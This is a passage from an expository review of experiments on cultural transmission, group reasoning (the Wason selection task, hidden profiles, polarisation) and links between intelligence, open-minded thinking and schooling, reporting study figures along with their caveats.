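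The researchers created ten starting groups of 15 people who worked alone. Each group then started two separate populations, which each ran for another 11 generations of 15 people. In one population, newcomers could see the previous generation's scores before choosing whom to learn from, while in the other they chose without seeing scores. The two populations in each pair therefore began with the same discoveries and differed only in whether newcomers had this information.

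Two methods became common. Selection sort compares the first image with each of the others, then the second with each of those after it, and so on. It always works and uses the same 15 comparisons in the same order. Gnome sort compares neighbouring images. When two swap, the user follows the moved image back along the row until it stops swapping, then returns to where that sweep began. This takes five comparisons if the images start in order and about 11 on average if they start in random order. Gnome sort is harder to describe and learn than selection sort because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

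Only 13% of the people who worked alone at the start used gnome sort, but it came to dominate eight of the ten populations in which newcomers could see scores. Selection sort dominated nine of the ten populations in which scores were hidden. Average performance in the last four generations was 0.51 with visible scores and 0.43 without, compared with 0.33 for the people who worked alone at the start.

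Seeing the scores did not make gnome sort easier to learn. About 65% of the people who learned from a high performer failed to become one. But more people tried to learn it, so enough succeeded for it to persist. In a follow-up, people who worked alone for 52 trials, as many as four generations get in total, did better than participants who learned from earlier generations without seeing scores, but worse than those who could see them.

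This comes close to an experiment on an institutional norm. Random assignment kept ability roughly equal in both sets of populations, which differed only in a rule about what information was public. The rule preserved a learned thinking skill that most individuals would never have invented. The benefit was mostly in efficiency, though. Gnome sort and selection sort both put the images in the right order every time when people carry them out correctly, so populations that came to favor gnome sort had found a method that took less work, not a more accurate one.

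### An appealing mistake

Seeing others' scores may not be enough to make people abandon a wrong answer that looks right. In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 480 people to feed nine virtual plants with blue, yellow and red nutrients, which cost 2, 6 and 10 units respectively, without telling them the costs. Chains ran for four generations of three people. Each newcomer saw the written advice and final scores of three members of the previous generation and picked one to learn from.

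The colour of a nutrient made no difference to a plant, and neither did a second helping. The score for a trial was

$$72 + (\text{number of plants fed}) \times (\text{a random number from 60 to 100}) - \text{cost}$$

so the best solution was one blue nutrient per plant, at a cost of 18 and with an average score of 774. For half the participants the plants were all grey. For the other half they were coloured, and many people in this group matched the nutrients to the plants. They gave red to a red plant and mixed blue with red for a purple one. Matching the whole field costs 98 units, more than five times as much as the best solution, and brings the average score down to 694.

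The scores of the solutions people passed on rose by about 17 points per generation with grey plants and by about 3 with coloured plants, the latter statistically indistinguishable from no change. The evidence that the two rates differ is fairly modest (*p* = 0.036). Costs diverged more clearly, falling by 5.5 units per generation in the grey group but not falling in the coloured group.

The participants with coloured plants were no worse at choosing whom to copy. They picked the highest scorer 78% of the time, compared with 72% in the grey group. But they tried fewer things, with about 52% of their solutions unique, against 78% in the grey group, and the advice they passed on was more alike. When all three people they could copy were matching colours, picking the highest scorer still meant copying a colour-matcher. Random variation in scores also helped to hide the mistake, since a matched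 field would beat the best possible one in about 30% of single trials. The grey group coped with the same amount of randomness, so noise alone can't explain the failure.

Saral and colleagues compare colour-matching to folk remedies that resemble the illness or organ they are meant to treat. The experiment shows that such a practice can survive on its appeal alone, without a hidden benefit such as bringing a community together. However, four generations is a short time, and the coloured chains might have improved eventually.

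### Apes, monkeys and children

Other apes learn from one another, but their traditions build up very little. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but the children did far better on tests of social learning, communication and reading others' intentions. The researchers took this as evidence that humans have a special aptitude for acquiring culture, and that toddlers' general intelligence is much like a chimpanzee's.

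The primatologist Christophe Boesch objected to the comparison because the testers were human, so only the children were dealing with a member of their own species. The children had also spent more than two years with people who talked to them and taught them, so their scores reflect some learning as well as innate capacity. Equal performance at two and a half doesn't mean that adults of the two species reason equally well about causes.

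Other experiments suggest that chimpanzees are less willing than children to give up a working method for a better one. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* (O'Madagain and Tomasello, 2022) describes a test in which chimpanzees that had already solved a problem watched three others solve it in another way. The observers kept to their own method, even when the new one would have earned a bigger reward, whereas children switched. If animals copy only when they have no solution of their own, improvement soon stops, because everyone adopts the first method that works and ignores better ones. Children err in the other direction by copying actions that obviously do nothing, which apes don't, and they conform more when other children are watching.

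Zwirner and Thornton report a similar contrast from an experiment that gave children, capuchin monkeys and chimpanzees a puzzle box with three stages, each offering a better reward than the last. Only the children reached the final stage, and only they taught and imitated one another. Zwirner and Thornton doubt that this proves teaching or imitation was necessary, because nobody tested whether the children would have failed without them. They also cite baboons whose recall of patterns on a touch screen improved from one animal to the next, which suggests that some cultural accumulation needs no special human ability.

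### Manioc and Hadza bows

Laboratory tasks last minutes, and the participants are mostly students or people recruited online, whereas field cases involve skills that people depend on. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* (Richerson and Boyd, 2020) discusses bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide and is safe to eat only after long soaking and toasting. Small amounts of cyanide do serious harm over the years, but nobody can taste them, so a cook who cuts the procedure short to save work notices nothing wrong.

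In this case individual experimentation can do harm, because the evidence of a person's own senses favours the dangerous shortcut. People who follow custom do better than those who trust what they can observe. Richerson and Boyd conclude that some good practices survive only if people keep to them "in the face of individual intelligence". The example shows how a tradition can persist without understanding, but not whether anyone understood it when it began, since the people who developed it left no account of their reasons.

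In response to both the manioc case and the wheel experiment, O'Madagain and Tomasello argue that people need to understand why a practice works to adapt it when conditions change. Without knowing that soaking removes a poison, for example, someone who has to use a new vessel or a different root can't tell which steps matter. The two also argue that people pass on reasons along with practices, and that this explains much of the speed of recent cultural change.

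According to Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, interviews with bow makers among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, suggest that the makers have a limited understanding of how the relevant variables affect a bow's efficiency. A bow is hard to understand because its features interact. For instance, adjusting the string to make the arrow fly faster may also increase vibration and leave the bow worse overall. A maker can copy a good design without being able to predict such effects.

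Interviews may miss knowledge that is hard to put into words. In the Gothenburg wheel experiment, the same people looked more or less knowledgeable depending on whether researchers gave them a picture test or assessed the theories they wrote. A bow maker may also recognise a fault by feel but struggle to describe it. The interviews are good evidence that skilled makers lack a full theory of the bow, but weaker evidence that they work without causal reasoning. Saral and colleagues say that neither the interviews nor the earlier experiments rule out a role for causal reasoning.

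### Population size and lost tools

In the sorting experiment, gnome sort survived because enough people tried to learn it. Muthukrishna and Henrich's collective brain hypothesis extends this idea to whole societies. Under this hypothesis, a society's ability to create and keep good ideas depends largely on how many people exchange ideas and how well connected those people are, and less on its cleverest individuals.

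If each learner has a 10% chance of finding an improvement, a chain with one learner per generation, like the wheel chains, finds one in 10% of generations. With 20 learners per generation, at least one finds an improvement 88% of the time, and the others can all adopt it if they recognise it as better. Richerson and Boyd argue that a learner also benefits from having more people to observe, up to some limit. A young chimpanzee learns its skills almost entirely from its mother, while a human child can compare many adults and copy the best of them.

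Tasmania is the most disputed test of this idea. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago, and it had perhaps 4,000 inhabitants when Europeans arrived. By then the Tasmanians had an unusually small set of tools. The archaeological record shows that their ancestors made bone tools and ate fish, but that both practices disappeared several thousand years ago.

Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that the population had become too small to maintain its more difficult skills. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. The typical copy falls short by an amount α, and β measures how much copies vary, so a few learners overshoot and surpass their teacher. With *N* learners, the change in average skill from one generation to the next is

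$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

With more learners, somebody is more likely to surpass the teacher and become the person the next generation copies. Skill holds steady when *N* equals e^(α/β − 0.577). A skill that is fairly easy to copy, with α five times β, needs about 83 people, while a hard one, with α nine times β, needs about 4,550, so a population of 4,000 would slowly lose it. These two ratios are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured them for Tasmanian skills. The model explains how people can lose their most complicated tools and keep their simple ones without becoming any less intelligent.

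Critics reject both the model and its application. Dwight Read replied that Tasmanian technology suited the conditions people lived in, so its simplicity need not indicate loss. Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues later questioned the assumption that everyone learns from the single best person, and argued that the evidence does not support population size as a general explanation of complexity. The results of comparative studies also conflict. Michelle Kline and Boyd found that larger island populations in Oceania had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones. Collard and colleagues found in a sample of hunter-gatherers that the risk of food shortage predicted toolkits better than population size did.

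Tasmania can't settle the argument because it is a single case, and its isolation, climate and food supply all changed over the same long period. The Polar Inuit's loss of the kayak is clearer evidence that a community can lose a skill it still needs. But that loss followed an epidemic, so it shows the danger of having only a few people who know a skill and is little help in estimating how large a population has to be to keep its skills in ordinary times.

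### Why inheritance needs accurate feedback

Before the experiment with coloured plants, Saral and colleagues ran a version in which newcomers chose whose advice to follow without seeing anyone's score. Neither group improved significantly, not even the one with grey plants. Some people presumably still found improvements, since they could learn from their own trials, but newcomers had no good way to tell who had found them.

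People can sometimes improve an inherited object without being told how well earlier versions performed. In ten chains of the basket experiment, people watched a basket being built but never heard how much rice it had carried, yet eight of those chains finished with a better basket than they began with. People could probably judge for themselves whether a basket looked flimsy. Zwirner and Thornton also describe an experiment with weight-bearing devices made of clay and reeds, in which people who examined finished devices without learning how well they had worked made no progress over the generations. Understanding can make up for some missing feedback, but only where people can learn enough from the inherited object about how it works.

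Feedback can also go out of date. *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* describes a fishing game in which players left messages for their successors about which fish to aim for or which bait to use. Over six generations, chains of players improved when the game's causal rules stayed the same, but not when they changed. Each player in the changing game saw only one stable set of rules, so a player could leave accurate advice about bait that was wrong by the time a successor used it.

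What people hand down affects how easily their successors can recover from such mistakes. In *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy* (Perez and Derex, 2026), 400 adults assigned guests to rooms over ten trials, trying to please as many guests as possible. Some inherited a complete arrangement, and others only a rule of thumb of the form "X and Y must be neighbours". Those with a complete arrangement tried 7.8 different arrangements on average, and those with a rule of thumb tried 9.2, about the same as people who inherited nothing. Both groups outscored the people they learned from. When people passed on rules, the share of correct rules rose over the generations, which suggests that they were gradually building a more accurate picture of the problem.

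Inherited practices, including rules of thumb, still need testing. A tradition like manioc processing can persist for generations without giving its followers useful feedback, but selective copying could have improved it only if differences in health somehow affected whom people copied. In the laboratory, a clock, a scale or a computer measured exactly what the participants were trying to improve. Outside the laboratory, people often copy those whose success has little to do with whether their beliefs are true. A healer may become famous because most patients would have recovered anyway, and Smaldino and McElreath's simulated laboratories prospered by publishing more. Copying successful people therefore makes a community's beliefs more reliable only to the extent that people succeed by being right.

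## Experiments on reasoning alone and in groups

In conversation, people exchange reasons as well as answers, so a listener can sometimes judge an answer by the reasons given for it, without knowing the speaker's track record. Psychologists have measured how much this helps by giving the same problems to individuals and to groups.

### The selection task

The best-known of these problems is the selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule "every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other".

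Only a card with a vowel and an odd number would break the rule. The A might have an odd number on its back, and the 7 might have a vowel. The K doesn't matter, because the rule concerns only vowels. The 4 doesn't matter either, because neither a vowel nor a consonant on its back would break the rule. The answer is therefore A and 7, but people commonly choose A and 4, the two cards that the rule mentions.

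In Moshman and Geil (1998), three of the 32 people who worked alone (9%) solved the task. Picking one of the 16 possible combinations at random would succeed 6% of the time. Of 20 groups of five or six people, 75% solved it. Majority voting could not have produced this result, because the jury theorem implies that when most people favour the same wrong answer, a majority vote is less likely to be right than one person is.

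Perhaps each successful group had one member who knew the answer and persuaded the rest. If 9% of people can solve the task alone, a group of five has a 1 − 0.91⁵ = 38% chance of including a solver, and a group of six has a 43% chance. The groups succeeded nearly twice as often. But the 9% estimate is based on only three solvers, and if the true rate were 20%, between 67% and 74% of groups would include one. More direct evidence comes from the groups whose members first tried the task alone. Sperber reports in *Reasoning as a social competence* that 80% of these groups succeeded, including some in which nobody had found the answer beforehand.

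Later experiments found smaller gains. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) cites two of them. In one, by Maciejovsky and Budescu, 9% of individuals and 50% of groups were right. In the other, by Mercier and colleagues in Japan, 20% of individuals and 63% of groups were. The largest test, *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021), collected 500 group discussions, nearly all short text chats between about three paid online workers. The share of correct answers rose from 11% before the chat to 33% after it. In 18 pilot groups of volunteers from a university psychology department, it rose from 19% to 57%. The researchers discarded 160 chats that were too short, were of poor quality or had too few active members, so ordinary online groups might gain less. In 44% of the groups that ended with the right answer, no member had solved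 the task alone.

Agreement in these chats was a poor sign that a group was right. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, rescored 100 of the groups. Average accuracy rose in 41 of them and fell in 4. Full agreement was reached in 24 groups, 11 on the right answer and 13 on a wrong one. AI agents that started from the same answers agreed far more often. The count of 24 includes the last recorded choices of people who never wrote anything, about a fifth of all participants. Counting only the people who wrote, 57% of groups agreed.

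Discussion helps more than people expect. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues (2015) asked several samples to estimate how well individuals and groups do on the selection task. Every sample, including one of psychologists of reasoning, underestimated how much better groups do.

### Arguments or confidence

Groups might improve because members recognise good arguments, or because they follow whoever sounds most certain and that person is often right. Trouche, Sander and Mercier tried to tell these explanations apart in four experiments, published in 2014 as *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. In the simplest, 42 students in Paris solved three short problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs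 5 cents. The tempting answer is 10 cents, which is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

After each problem, the students read a printed argument from an earlier participant, with no sign of how confident that person had been. They changed 18 of 40 wrong answers after reading an argument for the right answer, but none of 35 right answers after reading an argument for the wrong one.

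An online experiment used a puzzle in which Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, the married Paul is looking at her. Most participants answered that nobody could tell, because the puzzle doesn't give Linda's marital status.

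After reading a printed version of this argument, 65 of the 166 people who had given the tempting answer switched to the correct one, and 62 of those 65 could then explain the solution. The more confident half were no less likely to change their minds than the less confident half (42% compared with 36%). When the researchers altered the puzzle so that the same argument was no longer valid, it misled only 1 of 26 people.

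When students in Neuchâtel, Switzerland, discussed the puzzle face to face in groups, correct answers rose from 22% to 63%. Confident people have more chance to dominate in face-to-face discussion, but all 11 groups that included someone with the right answer adopted it, even though in four of them somebody else was the most confident member. (The researchers excluded one group that knew the standard answer but reasonably objected that a widower might be neither married nor unmarried.) Afterwards, 39% of the students solved two new versions alone. The right answer to one of them was "Cannot be determined", so discussion had taught these students how to reason about such puzzles, and they weren't just repeating "yes".

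Trouche and colleagues chose problems on which arguments should matter most, but confidence still mattered on one of them. Ten-year-olds with the right answer prevailed in 14 of 15 groups on two arithmetic problems, but in only 8 of 13 on a third, about the profit from buying and selling a stamp. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. The more confident person was wrong in 12 pairs, and 7 of those pairs adopted that person's answer.

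Good arguments can also spread through a crowd. Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, had 1,958 visitors to science fairs in France work on a problem silently and then discuss it with their neighbours, in rooms of about 60 people. Correct answers rose from 12% to 84% on the puzzle about Linda and from 41% to 91% on a version of the bat-and-ball problem. The study had no comparison group that continued in silence. In an earlier, smaller experiment, participants who could see their neighbours' answers but not talk improved more slowly than those who could talk.

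### The argumentative theory

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber explain such results with an argumentative theory of reasoning. They propose that reasoning evolved to help people persuade others and judge others' arguments. If it had evolved to help individuals correct their own beliefs, it would be odd that people fail at elementary logic and look mainly for reasons to support what they already think.

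Speakers who want to persuade benefit from finding reasons for their own side, so the arguments people produce are biased. Speakers can also be lazy, because offering the first plausible reason and improving it only if somebody objects is easier than anticipating every objection. Listeners have more to lose, since they will be misled if they accept every argument and will learn nothing from people who know better if they reject them all. So we would expect people to judge other people's arguments more carefully than their own, especially when they disagree with the conclusion.

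These tendencies complement each other when people disagree but all want the right answer. Each person looks for the best case for one answer, and the others look for faults in it. Someone thinking alone produces the same biased arguments, but nobody objects to them. In Trouche and colleagues' pilot studies, only about 5% of participants changed their answers while writing out a justification. If the theory is right, a community can reach reliable conclusions without impartial members, as long as its members disagree and its rules let them answer one another.

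The experiments fit this theory but can't show what reasoning evolved for. Massolo and Traversi mention the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's proposal in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*. She proposes that people build many of their mental tools through culture, from a small genetic starter kit. If the ability to argue is one of these tools, it is learned rather than innate, but groups of adults would perform the same way in either case.

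Solitary reflection may also work better than the theory suggests. *Thinking together* (Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante, 2026) cites research by Bago and colleagues in which people judged headlines quickly and then had a chance to rethink. Rethinking reduced their belief in false headlines but not in true ones.

A more practical objection is that discussion may work only when people can easily recognise the right answer once somebody explains it. Trouche and colleagues accept much of this. They cite a study of probability problems that experts had long disputed, in which arguments for the standard answer were no more convincing than arguments against it. In another study, discussion made 13-year-olds worse at a physics problem that depended on angular speed, a concept they had probably never encountered.

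Groups may also need a member who already has the answer. Massolo and Traversi asked 115 Argentine students to judge whether eight arguments were logically valid, first alone and then in groups of four or five. No group judged an argument correctly unless at least one member had done so alone. When only one member had, the group was right 27% of the time. But these were yes-or-no questions, so that member may have guessed and had no reasons to offer the group. Some of the online groups solved the selection task without such a member, which suggests that people can sometimes build an answer together, at least on that task.

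The subject of an argument also matters. When Massolo and Traversi used arguments about abortion with another 111 students, groups still did better than individuals overall, at 77% against 67%. But the groups sided with the initial majority more often than with a lone member who had the right answer.

### How discussion goes wrong

The argumentative theory predicts that groups will reason poorly when all their members start with the same belief. Massolo and colleagues gave 239 students a set of short arguments to judge. One had the premises that no writers are actresses and that some famous women are actresses, and the conclusion that some writers aren't famous women. The conclusion is believable but doesn't follow, because the premises could be true even if every writer were a famous woman. Individuals correctly rejected invalid but believable arguments 61% of the time and groups only 50%,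 although groups did better on the whole test (76% against 71%). The statistical analysis counted each group member separately even though each group gave a joint answer, so the evidence that groups did worse on these arguments is weaker than the *p*-value of 0.014 suggests.

Groups can also fail when their members hold different pieces of the evidence, a situation psychologists call a hidden profile. Suppose three people must choose between two job candidates. Candidate A has six strengths and candidate B has three. All three people know B's strengths, but each knows only two of A's, with no overlap. Each person therefore sees more strengths in B and prefers B, although together they know of twice as many strengths in A.

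Discussion may not solve the problem, because facts that everyone knows are more likely to come up. If each person has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, each of B's strengths has a 1 − 0.6³ = 78% chance of coming up, but each of A's has only a 40% chance. On average, the group will hear about 2.4 strengths for each candidate, so A's advantage disappears. Since everybody preferred B at the start, nobody has much reason to keep asking. Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the first well-known experiment of this kind in 1985, with imaginary candidates for student president. Their groups mostly discussed what everyone already knew and usually did not choose the best candidate.

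Discussion among people who lean the same way can also make their views more extreme, an effect called group polarisation. In a French experiment from 1969, students who already favoured President de Gaulle favoured him more strongly after discussing him. One reason is that such a group produces more arguments for its own side than against it. Polarisation makes a group less reliable only if the group leans the wrong way to begin with.

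In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) tested discussion on political facts, where proof is rarely available. They had 250 students judge in groups of five whether statements were true or false. Every group decided by majority vote, but some could first chat for up to three minutes. They classed statements as easy, medium or hard by how many participants privately believed the right answer beforehand.

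| Statements | Individual votes, no chat | Group decisions, no chat | Individual votes, after chat | Group decisions, after chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 92% | 81% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 52% | 57% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 22% | 44% | 44% |

On easy statements, chatting made individual votes slightly more accurate but group decisions less accurate. Correlated errors can explain this. Five independent voters who are each right 77% of the time produce a correct majority 92% of the time, exactly as the silent groups did. At 81%, the individual accuracy after chatting, independent voters would reach 95%, but the groups that chatted reached only 83%. After talking, people tended to be right or wrong together, so voting added almost no accuracy. On hard statements this correlation helped, because a majority vote among independent people who are usually wrong is less accurate than one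 person's vote. The breakdown by difficulty was exploratory, but the pattern held up in several checks.

### Choosing who takes part

Whether pooling answers helps also depends on who gives them. Vercammen, Marcoci and Burgman (2021), in *Pre-screening workers to overcome bias amplification in online labour markets*, gave reasoning problems to 95 online workers, who answered alone. A computer then repeatedly drew random groups of up to 25 workers and took each group's most popular answer. The study therefore tests voting without discussion.

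Four of the problems set logic against belief, like the argument about writers and actresses. The workers averaged 36% on these, and larger groups did worse than smaller ones. If every problem were equally hard and errors were independent, a majority of 25 such people would be right only about 7% of the time. On nine other problems the workers averaged 40%, yet larger groups did better overall. Most of those problems had several wrong answers, so the right one could get the most votes without a majority.

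Vercammen and colleagues then drew groups only from the 35 workers who had solved at least two of four trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem. On the problems that set logic against belief, larger groups now did better than smaller ones. So the same voting rule lowered reliability with one set of people and raised it with another. Its effect depended more on ability than in the invented table of ability and norms, where good norms always helped. The screening analysis was exploratory, and large groups drawn from only 35 people overlap heavily, so the result needs repeating with new workers. A platform that screened its workers this way would be using an institutional rule to select for individual ability.

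### Judging false news

Real claims can seldom be settled by a quick proof. Carbone and colleagues asked 111 students to rate two true and two false news stories on a six-point scale, including a false one claiming that mammograms increase the risk of thyroid cancer. The students then discussed two of the stories for about six minutes each in groups of three, wrote down their own arguments about the other two, and rated each story again.

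Accuracy on false stories rose from 3.84 to 4.35 after discussion and from 3.88 to 4.08 after individual writing, though the change after writing was not statistically significant. The evidence that discussion helped more than writing is modest (*p* = 0.047). Accuracy on true stories fell from 3.30 to 3.15 across both conditions, a change that could easily be due to chance. Discussion may have helped people recognise falsehood, or it may have made them somewhat more suspicious in general, which would also raise scores on false stories.

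Of the 45 students whose partners had been more accurate than they were, 30 improved, but only 16 of the 44 whose partners had been less accurate got worse, so the students didn't simply move towards their partners' views. In the four groups where everyone had believed the false story, 5 of the 12 members rejected it after talking. This is the opposite of polarisation, but 12 people are too few to establish how common it is. The study used only four stories, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis.

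### How far a laboratory group resembles an institution

These experiments leave out some of the main strengths and weaknesses of institutions. Most of the groups had no leader and met once, for a few minutes. Their members had no reputation to protect, no superior in the room and no career that depended on the answer. Scientists often have all three, which may make them slower to give up a claim. But they also have time to collect new evidence, and a written record lets critics who never met them find mistakes years later.

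The experimenters did give the groups rules. Most participants had to answer alone before hearing anyone else, several experiments required a consensus, and Carbone and colleagues made every member speak in turn. The online groups that tackled the selection task had less structure, and a fifth of the people in Shao's sample stayed silent. Those groups also gained less than most face-to-face groups, but they differed in their members and medium, so the difference in rules may not be the reason.

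Only a few of the experiments varied a rule while keeping the kind of people the same. In Moshman and Geil's study, 8 of the 10 groups whose members first worked alone solved the task, compared with 7 of the 10 that started together. That difference is far too small to show whether answering alone first helps. Burdea and Woon's comparison is more informative because it changed only whether people could talk before voting. But the better rule depended on how hard the question was, and a real committee often can't tell an easy question from a hard one that looks easy.

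## Schooling, training and differences between individuals

In the study by Vercammen and colleagues, majority voting began to help once they included only people who had solved a few trick questions. Such screening works because people differ in how well they reason, and those who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on others.

In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) measured how closely reasoning is tied to general ability. Their 331 participants took the selection task, a test of whether people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, and two tests of whether people take account of how common something is. They also took ten tests of problem solving, working memory and control of attention. A statistical model estimated what the tests in each group had in common, setting aside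 the random error in any single test.

The common factors for general ability and reasoning correlated at 0.54. If both follow a bell curve, the person with more general ability in a random pair will also be the better reasoner about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Control of attention explained the entire link between working memory and reasoning, perhaps because trick questions require people to hold back the first answer that comes to mind.

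Psychologists disagree about what explains the rest. The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that good reasoning also takes a willingness to reflect, which intelligence tests don't measure. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, review 25 years of work with a questionnaire about considering other opinions and contrary evidence. People who score high do better on a wide range of reasoning tasks, often even after researchers adjust for cognitive ability. They also tend to be less superstitious, with correlations between −0.38 and −0.59 in the group's later studies. But the questionnaire relies on what people say about themselves, and small changes in wording can affect the results. When researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion", the questionnaire's correlation with religious belief weakened from −0.42 to −0.20, probably because religious people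 had taken "belief" to mean their faith, while others had thought of something easier to give up.

Timothy Bates of the University of Edinburgh takes the opposite view. Dolan (2025) reports in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* that Bates analysed tests from 1,570 Australian twins. Their scores on problems like the bat-and-ball problem fell under the same general factor as vocabulary and number puzzles, with no sign of a separate factor for rationality. Identical twins resembled each other more than fraternal twins did, which points to a strong genetic influence. But the reasoning test was short and largely arithmetical. In *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, Erceg, Galić and Bubić used a broader set of tasks and found only a weak common factor, which numeracy and open-minded thinking mostly explained.

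### Favouring one's own side

Intelligence helps much less when nothing warns people that they might be biased. Stanovich and Richard West told one group of American students that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Another group read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, the American car it actually described, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students above the median in intelligence were as biased as those below it.

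Psychologists call this tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own side myside bias. Stanovich explains the missing link with intelligence by arguing that more intelligent people are better at setting their beliefs aside when told to, as the instructions for logic puzzles usually require. Each student in the car experiment saw only one version, so nothing prompted them to ask what they would think with the countries reversed. *What intelligence tests miss*, published by the British Psychological Society, describes a similar pattern for several other errors. Suppose one group of patients hears that 90% of people survive an operation and another hears that 10% die. A clever person who heard both would notice that they are equivalent, but someone who hears only one has nothing to compare it with.

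Most of these experiments used university students, whose intelligence varies less than the public's, and this narrower range makes correlations harder to detect. Yet later research on other tasks has mostly produced similar results. In the two studies of *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, myside bias explained much of people's tendency to accept false claims, but none of 15 measures of individual differences reliably predicted who had it. Even open-minded thinking, which is close to avoiding myside bias by definition, did not. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* is a partial exception, since some of the traits it measured did reduce people's leniency towards fallacies they agreed with. If the main finding holds for scientists, recruiting more intelligent people will help a field solve problems but do little to stop its members favouring their own theories.

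### Schools and literacy

All these participants had been to school. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Central Asia, many of whom had not. He told them that all bears in the snowy Far North are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North, then asked what colour the bears there are. Many unschooled villagers declined to answer because they had never been there. When he asked which of a hatchet, a log, a hammer and a saw didn't belong, they refused to leave out the log because the tools were useless without it. Villagers with even a little schooling usually gave the answers he expected.

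A person who declines to answer a question about bears they have never seen is applying a sensible standard of evidence, and may still be able to answer it. In later research, unschooled people did much better on such arguments when they were about an imaginary world. Henrich, Blasi and colleagues (2022), in *A Cultural Species and its Cognitive Phenotypes*, conclude from work since the 1960s that populations hardly differ in their capacity to reason but differ a great deal in their habits of thought. Luria's comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of schooling, because the villagers who had lessons were often the ones working on the new collective farms.

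Schooling and literacy usually come together, so it is hard to tell which of them changes how people think. The Vai of Liberia made it possible to study the two separately, because they had invented their own script and taught it outside school. In *Literacy without Schooling*, Scribner and Cole set out to test the effects of literacy alone. They reported in a 1981 book that people who could read only the Vai script were generally no better at sorting objects or solving logic problems than people who couldn't read. The Vai-script readers did better at tasks close to their own use of writing, such as giving clear instructions to someone who wasn't there, as a letter writer must. Schooling had a broader effect, especially on how well people could explain their answers. Scribner and Cole did not assign anyone to a script or a school, but their results count against the idea that literacy by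 itself transforms how people think.

More recent research suggests that schooling may also affect abilities that psychologists had thought universal. In *The cultural construction of "executive function"*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave standard tests of mental control to 283 children and teenagers in four groups. One group was in the United Kingdom, and another was made up of Tsimane children in Bolivia, whose teachers often didn't share their language. The other two came from closely related peoples in the Kunene region of Namibia and Angola, one with good schools and one with none.

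In one test the children sorted cards by colour and then had to switch to sorting by shape, which British children can usually do by the age of five. Among those over ten, every British child switched, as did 40 of the 41 schooled Kunene children, but 7 of the 20 unschooled Kunene children kept sorting by the old rule. All the British children and 91% of the schooled Kunene children could repeat at least two words in reverse order. Most of the other children couldn't, even after up to four explanations.

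Schooling did not close every gap between the groups. When children repeated a list of words in the original order, 27 of the 76 British children remembered more than four, compared with only 7 of the 207 children in the other three groups combined. Kroupin and colleagues suspect that children learn tricks such as silently rehearsing a list from living in an industrial society. They also say that the causal role of schooling has not been confirmed, because nobody assigned the children to schools at random, and nutrition, stress or genes might contribute. These scores also don't measure how well the children reason about their own surroundings. Mostly unschooled adults have outperformed schooled Westerners on tests of flexible thinking that involve more realistic decisions.

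### What a year of school adds

Studies in countries where everybody goes to school can estimate the effect of staying longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. The main difficulty is that children who score well on intelligence tests tend to stay in school longer anyway, so the paper grouped the datasets by how researchers had dealt with this.

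| Method | Gain per extra year of education |
|---|---|
| Compare people who had the same test score earlier in life | 1.2 IQ points |
| Compare people before and after a law lengthened schooling | 2.1 points |
| Compare children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 points |

One of the reforms raised compulsory schooling in Norway from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes how researchers compared the scores of over 100,000 young men entering military service and estimated a gain of 3.7 points per extra year of schooling. Across the studies of reforms, gains were no smaller among people tested around the age of 70 than among 18-year-olds. It is less certain that the gain of 5.2 points lasts, because nobody had followed those children into adulthood.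 That gain was also larger on tests of reading, arithmetic and other subjects that schools teach directly (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8).

The estimate of 1.2 points is probably too high, because childhood test scores partly reflect luck. Suppose two ten-year-olds both score 110, but one was unlucky that day and the other was lucky. The unlucky child is more able, so is more likely to go to university and to score higher as an adult whether or not university helps. If we compare children with the same score, we will mistake this difference for an effect of university. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, corrected for this error and for a crude adult test in one of the British datasets. The estimated effect of higher education fell to 0.4 points per year, or a little over one point for a three-year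 degree.

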